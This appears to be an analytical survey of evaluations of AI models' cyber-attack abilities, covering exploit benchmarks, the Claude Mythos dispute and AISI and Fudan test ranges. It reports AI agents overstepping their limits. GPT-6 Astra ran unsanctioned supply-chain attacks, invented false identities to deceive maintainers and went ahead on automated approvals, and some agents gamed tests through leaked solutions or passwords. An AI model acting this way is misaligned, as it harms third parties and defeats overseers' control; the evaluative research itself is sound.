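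Sinha and colleagues found that a clean start also helps because models make more mistakes when their earlier answers contain mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, and nearly all of them got the first turn right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then altered the record of each model's earlier turns so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. The larger that share, the more errors the models made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but mistakes in the record reduced their accuracy just as much.

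For these models, a golden solution removes a real source of failure. The newer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432. If each step had the same chance of success, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of 99.99% per step. These were leading models in 2025, and their successors are considerably more capable. But adding numbers from a list is far simpler than attacking a network, and the measure does not account for a model's ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

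Recovery may matter more than the error rate. A model that has a 0.9 chance of success at each of five stages has a 0.59 chance of completing the chain. If it can repair half of its failures, its chance rises to 0.95 at each stage and 0.77 for the chain. How often agents recover seems to depend on the feedback they get. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents tend not to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because error messages and failed tests reveal what went wrong. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes more often but, without such feedback, stay stuck. An attack on a network probably falls between the two, because a failed command usually returns an error at once, but an intruder who sets off a silent alarm gets no message.

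People who build agents can also add the checks themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small pieces, checking each piece for errors and voting among several answers. At 99.99% accuracy per step and without recovery, the chance of completing a million steps would be practically zero. This approach requires a task that divides cleanly and errors that the system can detect locally. When an attacker's task meets both conditions, the attacker could get much further than the product of the model's unaided success rates would suggest.

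## Experiments that give the same task with more or less help

In the worked example, giving the model the bottleneck step raised the success rate tenfold, but the rates were made up. To measure how much a piece of help matters in practice, researchers keep the task and the model the same and change the information the model starts with.

### Known flaws with and without a description

An exploit is an input or program that lets an attacker take advantage of a software flaw. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether AI agents could exploit 15 real flaws, 14 of them from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Each agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and five attempts at each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their published descriptions, but only one (7%) without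 them. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

The description clearly helped, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because the sample had only fifteen flaws. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 98% with the description and from near zero to 32% without it. The figures also count a flaw as exploited if any of the five attempts worked. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time.

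Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. This breakdown, from Fang and colleagues' own results, complicates their conclusion that finding the flaw was the hard part. Evaluators who ran the two stages separately would have recorded 33% for finding the flaw and 87% for exploiting it. By multiplying the two rates, they would have predicted about four complete successes instead of one.

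Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because an agent that exploits 87% of the flaws described to it should very rarely exploit only one in five. The description probably helps by confirming that the flaw is real as well as identifying it, whereas an agent working alone may name the right flaw among several guesses and not know which to pursue. The unaided agent also had to find the flaw as well as exploit it, yet its runs averaged 21 actions, compared with 24 for runs with the description. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because GPT-4 could hold only a limited amount of text at once.

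Which of the two figures matters depends on the attacker. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no description exists. A one-day is a publicly known flaw that the target hasn't repaired. Anyone can read the description of a one-day, so a test that supplies it gives the model only what a real attacker would have. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

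An attacker can also learn where to look from a patch. Starting from security patches, Mythos caused a system crash with 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows and built eight working exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. It built another eight from 18 Firefox patches. So a software company that publishes a patch also gives attackers the information that helped GPT-4 so much, and every customer is exposed until they install the patch.

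### Guidance through the steps

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions into a series of questions that lead towards the hidden text the model must find. In unguided mode, the model gets only the task. In guided mode, it answers the questions in order. The last question is the task itself, so the success rates in the two modes are directly comparable. A third score gives partial credit for the share of questions answered correctly. Each model had one attempt.

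| Model | Unguided | Guided | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Guidance helped four models, hurt three and made no difference to one. On average it added 1.25 percentage points, or half a task. A different model led on each of the three scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks without guidance, GPT-4o solved the most with guidance, and o1-preview earned the most partial credit while solving only four tasks in each mode.

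Different action budgets may partly explain why guidance lowered three of the scores. An unguided model had 15 actions for the whole task, while a guided model had five for each question, so if it reached the last question unprepared, it had only five actions left to finish. Chance probably played a part too, since each of the three scores fell by only one task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had three attempts each, with four kinds of supporting software, guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations and lowered it in none. The difficulty of the hardest solved task increased most when Sonnet had a full terminal. Without guidance, Sonnet solved eight tasks, the hardest of which took the fastest human team 11 minutes. With guidance, it solved eleven, including one that took a team just over two hours.

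The questions both measure progress and give away answers. In one example, GPT-4o could not identify the file that contained the flaw. The next question named the file, and the model then solved the task. It earned four fifths of the partial credit, but the score does not show that the evaluators had supplied the file name. Hints were not always enough. The hardest task took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and no model could carry out the solution even when the guidance named the technique.

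### What newer benchmarks supply

Later benchmarks give the model anything from just a target to a flaw and its fix. The following comparison draws on *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

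| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench | The contract's code | Stealing simulated funds | Mythos Preview: all 12 flaws, in up to eight attempts each |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A web application, with no source code or description of the flaw | Any of eight harmful outcomes | OpenAI retired it as saturated |
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw | A crash that the official repair prevents | Claude Opus 4.6: 74% |
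| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description, the repair, and the program before and after it | Up to 16 abilities, the last of which is running any code | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |

Models don't always do better on benchmarks that give more help. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on SCONE-bench, which supplies little information, but succeeded on about a sixth of ExploitGym, which supplies a lot. The benchmarks also differ in task difficulty and scoring strictness, so evaluators can't tell from these scores how much the information helps. To measure that, they would have to test models on the same flaws at several levels of help, as Fang and colleagues did.

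Even a careful measurement of that kind would apply only to models of similar ability. In the logistic formula for the chance of success, P = σ(a(θ − b)), a description lowers the difficulty b. The effect on the result depends on where the model stood beforehand. GPT-4's odds of success went from 1 to 14 without the description to 13 to 2 with it, a change of

ln(13/2) − ln(1/14) = 4.5

on the logarithmic scale that the formula uses. If the description were worth the same 4.5 to every model, it would lift one that succeeds 0.1% of the time unaided to only 8%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time to nearly 100%. Those gains are 8 and 5 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4. A hint therefore makes the most difference to models of middling ability for the task, and a large gap between aided and unaided scores is a sign that unaided success may be one or two generations away.

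The history of CVE-Bench fits this account. OpenAI tested its models on 34 of the benchmark's 40 web applications and withheld the description and the source code, so the models had less help than GPT-4 did in 2024, when it was given the description. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the benchmark because it had become too easy for its models. Epoch AI likewise considers that Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench, whose harder tasks once seemed to require guidance.

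Some help contains no technical information. ExploitBench has a "nudged" version, in which the software running the test encourages a model that stops early and warns one that is about to run out of turns. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting successes from both versions. No other model achieved it on any flaw with the same standard software. An attacker could easily provide the same encouragement, so leaving it out risks underestimating the model.

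Training can also give a model information that the evaluators did not intend to supply. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore thinks that Astra's 100% score may be too high. It built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Memory does not explain Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra still ran code of its choice far more often on this version. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

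### One assigned flaw or any flaw

Astra's substitution would fail under ExploitGym's rules, which require a model to use the flaw it was assigned. Under those rules, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. When Cheng and colleagues counted every run that captured the hidden text through any flaw, the totals rose to 226 and 36. The looser count raises the stronger model's score by 44% and more than doubles the weaker one's, which reduces the ratio between them from about ten to about six.

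An attacker can use any flaw that works, so if the threat is a break-in, 226 is the relevant count and the strict rule understates the danger. The strict rule is still useful because it measures whether a model can develop an exploit from a given flaw, and it prevents one easy weakness in the test software from earning credit repeatedly. CyberGym similarly counts a crash only if the official repair would have prevented it. Without that restriction, frontier models cause crashes more than 95% of the time, according to Anthropic figures cited by Epoch AI.

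Assigning a flaw can also give the model an impossible task. ExploitGym includes flaws that may not allow an attacker to run code. Its creators estimated that 60–70% of the flaws allow this in the default setting, so Epoch AI calculates the success rate out of 65% of the tasks. For the same results, this raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27%.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

How much it helps to know where to look became a subject of public argument in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and then exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, replied that much of this ability was already widely available. His evidence, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, came from small, cheap models that analysed the flaws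 Anthropic had showcased.

Fort extracted the one function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and gave it to eight models, with a note on where its input came from and a request to assess its security. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole published chain of reasoning, another reconstructed part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code robust.

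A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that searching cut-out code is like finding a needle among a couple of straws instead of in a haystack. The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models received hints and a description of the flaw to look for. This is slightly overstated for the FreeBSD detection test, where the models got context but no outright description. Still, the context mentioned that a length value came from the incoming network message, which is a strong clue. Fort also concedes that the prompt probably encouraged the models to report something.

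Some arithmetic shows how much the isolation of the code matters. Choosing one function out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits of information, in the same unit that Phuong and colleagues used for expert help. It also removes most opportunities for false alarms. If a share r of functions contain a flaw, and a model flags a share s of the flawed functions and a share f of the sound ones, then the chance that a given alarm is real is

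P(flaw | alarm) = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose one function in 10,000 has a flaw and the model always flags it. If the model also wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. A test on a single flawed function can't detect this problem, because a model that called all code dangerous would get full marks.

Fort ran part of the missing test after a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Six models examined the flawed and repaired versions three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A repaired function looks much more suspicious than ordinary code, so the false alarm rate across a whole program would be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the alarms to be useful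 without further checks.

Fort's argument is that the surrounding system should do those checks, and should find the right code in the first place. On this view, isolating the function is a reasonable stand-in for what a well-designed search program would do, and the security expertise built into such a program matters more than the model. AISLE's *System Over Model* later tested the idea with a simple program that scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. Models as small as the cheapest in the first test detected the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, and the program turned up new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is a good answer to the claim that small models can't find the needle at all. It is a weaker answer on cost, since someone still has to sort the real alarms from the false ones, and AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more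 than the model. (Anthropic, of course, has the opposite interest.)

The small models fared worse at exploitation, even with more help. Fort told them which of FreeBSD's protections were missing and asked how they would proceed, and most gave sensible plans. Fort then described the main practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, and none of the models found the same solution. Several proposed others, but nobody ran them, so it is unclear whether they would work. Each follow-up question supplied a piece of analysis that Mythos Preview had done on its own. Fort says the experiments do not show that open models can discover and weaponise the flaw from beginning to end.

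Larger models also had uneven results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company Vidoc separately tested models on the OpenBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. General ability was therefore a poor guide to which model would recognise a given flaw.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it. Some of the earlier scepticism arose because several published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5.

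Epoch AI could not identify a public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the leading models. The benchmarks in its index mostly measure how well models build exploits and provide little evidence about discovery on its own, so the review had to use indirect evidence. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

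Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploitation was large and the advance in discovery uncertain. It thought Mythos Preview was probably better at discovery because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Exploitation and discovery support each other here, because building a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Fort's test on the repaired code is consistent with Epoch AI's view, since the small models lacked the ability to tell a real flaw from an apparent one.

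Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the model's contribution from that of the system around it. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* estimates that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they had a search system running on Claude Opus 4.6 and help from Anthropic's staff. In April, when the system ran on Mythos Preview, it accounted for roughly 234 fixes. If everything else had stayed the same, the system would have multiplied the monthly count by 2.6 and the new model by a further 3.6. Spending and staff effort probably changed too, so these are upper guesses at best, but they make it hard to argue that either the model or the system alone explains the whole increase.

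More direct evidence on discovery came with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI gave it standard research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and asked it to compromise each. The supervising experts were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working exploits, in 12 hours for the operating system and 29 for the browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the customer version, which had accidentally made the task easier. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release.

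Astra had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. In Irregular's tests, without public internet access, it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke a fully hardened target. The targets also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the internet access or the extra copies alone. In another of OpenAI's tests, with 22 pieces of software and almost no known flaws to draw on, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. The critics' objection is therefore much weaker, at least for the strongest models, because these models no longer need someone to give them the relevant function. It still applies to claims about small models that are based on isolated code.

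### When the instructions set limits

A prompt can also restrict what a model may do. In AISI's trials of GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, the model worked on difficult cybersecurity challenges in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach any real system. An explicit ban on internet access cut the share of runs with attacks outside the assignment from 12% (60 of 499) to 0.4% (2 of 500). These were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that other people maintain.

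The experiment measured what Astra tends to do. The model, the tools and the simulated world were the same in both sets of runs, and a change in wording to forbid internet access reduced the attacks thirtyfold without making Astra less skilled. The experiment is poor evidence about capability because Astra invented false identities and tried to win the trust of software maintainers whose responses were written by a language model. Real maintainers might have been harder or easier to fool.

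Astra's recorded reasoning suggests that it knew its assignment had limits. In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, it considered the scope of its assignment every time. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated. An explicit rule probably works by leaving no room to interpret the assignment in a convenient way.

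The 12% depends on the scenario as well as the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, as Socket quotes it, put the rate at which Astra went beyond its authorised target at 0%, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fuller account, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), reports that Astra attacked more often than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate more than twice the system card's. These figures come from separate sets of results and should not be averaged, but they show that changing the scenario can greatly change a propensity score and even reverse a ranking.

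Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had worked out that nothing was real, the 12% would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. There is some reason not to dismiss them, because the simulations were based on several real incidents. In one, AISI ran a single challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so the incident is evidence about models of this kind and not about Astra itself.

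Explicit instructions can reveal an ability that a propensity test would miss. OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym with a vulnerable service next to the assigned target, to see whether models would attack the service without being told to. Astra seldom did. To study how well its monitors detected such attacks, OpenAI had to instruct Astra to carry them out, and Astra succeeded. Instructions can also hide an ability without changing it. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform.

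A human attacker would not forbid the attack, so the drop from 60 runs to 2 matters mainly for agents that overstep while doing legitimate work. Many real assignments will leave out something that seemed too obvious to mention, so the 12% condition is more realistic. Even with the rule, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks would expect about 40 attacks at the measured rate.

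## Full attack simulations on test networks

In most of the experiments so far, the model worked on one program, one flaw or one puzzle at a time. In a cyber range, it has to use its own results from one machine to attack the next, so a range is the most direct test of whether it can complete an attack alone. But the score depends heavily on where in the network the model starts, what defenses the network has and what the evaluators count as success.

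### How evaluators build and score a range

A range is a private network of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The attacker's machine usually runs Kali Linux, an operating system that includes common attack tools, and the other machines stand in for a company's web servers, staff computers and databases. The model writes a command, software runs it on the attacker's machine, and the model reads the output before choosing its next command. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software condenses the earlier text.

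In The Last Ones, a test network built by AISI, a model carries out a simulated attack on a small company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

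Evaluators score a range automatically by looking for something that only a successful intruder could have read or changed, such as a secret string in a database, a particular password, or a file in a folder that only an administrator can open. This check confirms that the model reached a machine but doesn't show how it got there. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of the 27 hidden strings in a practice network called Dante, and that the researchers later discovered it had looked up published solutions. In another experiment, the attacking agent read the defending agent's instructions, which were stored on a machine that the two agents shared. The instructions contained administrator passwords for the monitoring system and every machine it managed. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have mistaken the unintended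 help in both cases for skill.

### Average steps and completed runs

In April 2026, with network access and no active defenders, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. The average measures how far a model usually gets, which helps to track progress among models that all fail, while the completion rate measures how often the attacker ends up with the data.

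Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps can be misleading, because it describes neither the runs that succeeded nor the typical run that failed. If each of the three finished runs counts as 32 steps, they account for 96 of the 220 steps the model completed in total. The seven unfinished runs completed the other 124, or about 18 each, so when Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did.

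The average also predicts completion poorly when some steps are much harder than others. If a model has the same chance p of passing every step, and a failure ends the run, then

average steps = p + p² + … + p³²

completion rate = p³²

An average of 16 steps implies a p of about 0.953 and a completion rate of 22%. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have had only a 9% chance of failing all ten runs, which it did. An average of 22 steps implies a completion rate of 46%, but AISI observed 30%. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck in either case, but both results are lower than predicted, as one would expect if some of the later steps were especially hard.

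The average also depends on how finely the designers divided the route. If they had split an easy early step into five, every model would have gained four steps without getting any closer to the database. The completion rate doesn't have this problem, but it counts only finished attacks, so passwords stolen on the way don't count, even though a real criminal could sell them.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three completed runs to six between checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

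The same models did much better on isolated tasks. AISI has a separate set of self-contained cyber tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, although AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 had up to 40 times as many tokens and still failed seven times out of ten. Some of the difference is because the range is longer than any of the isolated tasks, but near-perfect scores on day-long tasks were a poor guide to how often the model would finish a longer attack across several machines.

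### What a fixed order can hide

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network of Cooling Tower, the AISI range built around industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

The published results fit two explanations. The newer checkpoint may have been better at attacking industrial equipment, or it may have been better only at attacking office networks, in which case the first checkpoint could have handled the equipment equally well.

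The problem arises in any range with stages in a fixed order, because the number of runs that test a late stage depends on success at the earlier ones. If a model gets through the office network 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs will reach the industrial equipment. If only a few runs reach it, they provide very little data. Improvement can also look more sudden than it is. A model may gain skill with industrial controls over several versions while its score stays at zero, then finish the range as soon as it gets past the office network.

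Evaluators could avoid this by adding a stage test that starts the model next to the industrial equipment. Such a test would also match a real threat, since an intruder might start from an engineer's stolen laptop or a supplier's remote connection. But the original result is still correct for an attacker who has only reached the office network, since the model failed the first checkpoint.

### Zero Energy

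The designers of both these ranges planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, has no such route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

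*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The company manages its Windows accounts in three separate groups, called forests, for corporate staff, network management and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The model starts on a Kali Linux machine that can reach the network, but it has no login for any of the company's accounts. Its objective is to take control of the Windows systems in the research domain by recovering the password hash of the main administrator account. A password hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

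AISI gave the models this objective and nothing else. The results were one-sided:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if AISI had counted that run as a failure, the model's success rate would have been 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this range is unlikely to be below about 78% (at 95% confidence). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, which, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, is a different task from breaking into it.

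Both Astra models did original research during the attacks. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a planted weakness may have made it unnecessary. AISI thinks the results support the "Critical" cyber rating. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

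Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, and that AISI did its GPT-6.2 Astra runs between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. The protective software was automatic, and nobody was there to respond to its alerts. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards, so they were no more exposed than those of a company two months behind on updates. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields login secrets, because it worked badly inside virtual machines. This may have helped the models, because their objective was itself a login secret.

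Other conditions made the attacks harder for the models, which had no internet access and so couldn't download tools or look up recently published flaws. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved them. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

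The network's simplicity could have made the attack easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most companies. An attacker has less to search in such a network, but also fewer mistakes to exploit and no employees to deceive.

### The router fault

The most important starting condition was unintended. The designers meant the models to start outside the company's defences, break into its outward-facing machines and work inwards. But a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could directly reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins. Although the models still had no password, AISI treats their starting position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

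The result still shows that both Astra models, starting with access to the internal network but no login, found their own route to control of the research domain in every attempt. The shortcut did not make the task easy, because the fault was in the range itself and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage when it failed. Many real attackers also start from a foothold they have bought or gained through a careless employee.

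AISI measured only how often the models took over the network once they could reach its internal machines, so the results don't show whether they could have broken in from outside. The fault raised the success rate greatly if getting past the outer machines was the main obstacle, but barely changed it if those machines would rarely have stopped the models.

The models' use of the shortcut isn't evidence that they needed it, since any sensible intruder takes the easiest way in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. At least one of the models can therefore sometimes break into exposed machines, but this is only weak evidence about whether the models could break into the specific machines at the edge of Zero Energy's network.

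AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model succeeds in every run from inside and 40% of runs from outside, its chance of getting in is about 40%. This assumes that breaking in leaves the model in as good a position as the foothold the evaluators provide. Its position might be worse if it has used half its budget, or better if it has picked up passwords along the way.

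### Gaining a foothold and using one

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai, tests entry and later movement on separate tracks. The entry track uses 15 real web applications with 110 flaws in total. Of these, 18 were unknown to the public, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers planted the other 36. The agent gets only the application's web address. The second track has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and the agent gets only the address of an entry point.

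Each agent attempted every task three times. The table gives each agent's average success rate and the share of tasks it solved at least once.

| Model | Entry, average | Entry, at least once | Inside, average | Inside, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
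| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

On average, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were almost level at entry, but GPT-5.5 did about twice as well once inside. An evaluator who tested only entry would have missed most of the difference between them. (Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials on the second track, and the researchers left those out of its score.)

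Every model had a higher average score inside the network than at entry, although for Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max the share of tasks solved at least once was smaller inside. Agents had up to 500 actions per task inside the network and 150 at entry, and the two scores measure different things, so the higher averages do not show that using a foothold is easier than gaining one. The entry score is the share of all known flaws that the agent exploited, but an intruder needs only one good flaw per target. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the 110 flaws at least once, and those 31 were spread over 12 of the 15 applications, or 80%. Not every flaw gives control of the server, so GPT-5.5's rate of gaining a foothold is probably below 80%, though it could be well above 16%.

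Researchers can't estimate GPT-5.5's success rate for a whole attack by multiplying its two averages, which would give 5%. The first average counts flaws. The second is closer to a measure of how much of each network an agent took over, because the best agents took over almost all of some networks and never got past the entry point in others. To estimate the success rate for a whole attack, researchers would have to connect each web application to a network and let the agent move from one to the other.

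Liu and colleagues also found that agents failed at entry mainly because they didn't explore enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. Telling the agents which addresses were vulnerable raised success by up to 22 percentage points, which fits this explanation.

Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on machines with nothing to exploit. The researchers had included 113 of these decoys among the 156 machines because most computers in a real company are no use to an intruder. If a test includes only vulnerable machines, the agent doesn't have to work out which ones are worth attacking, so the test is likely to overstate how well it would do in a real network.

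One failure shows that testing the stages of an attack separately can miss a skill needed to complete the whole attack. In the intended attack, the agent breaks into a company wiki, finds a password there for the company's code repository, reads the code of another application, and uses a new flaw in that application to take it over. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the password. An evaluator who divided this attack into stages would probably have given the agent the password at the start of the next stage. The agent might then have done well on every stage but still been unable to complete the attack, because it did not know what to look for before moving on.

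As in ExploitGym, the scoring left out some real successes, because agents earned credit at the entry stage only for flaws on the researchers' list. During the tests, agents found valid flaws that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that let an attacker write files anywhere on the server.

### Irregular's three suites

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on isolated challenges, multi-stage scenarios and real systems. Its Atomic suite has 22 well-defined challenges. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios that a model must complete from start to finish, recovering from its own failures. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, each with a concrete objective and no planted flaw.

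| Suite | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 100% | 94% | Average success |
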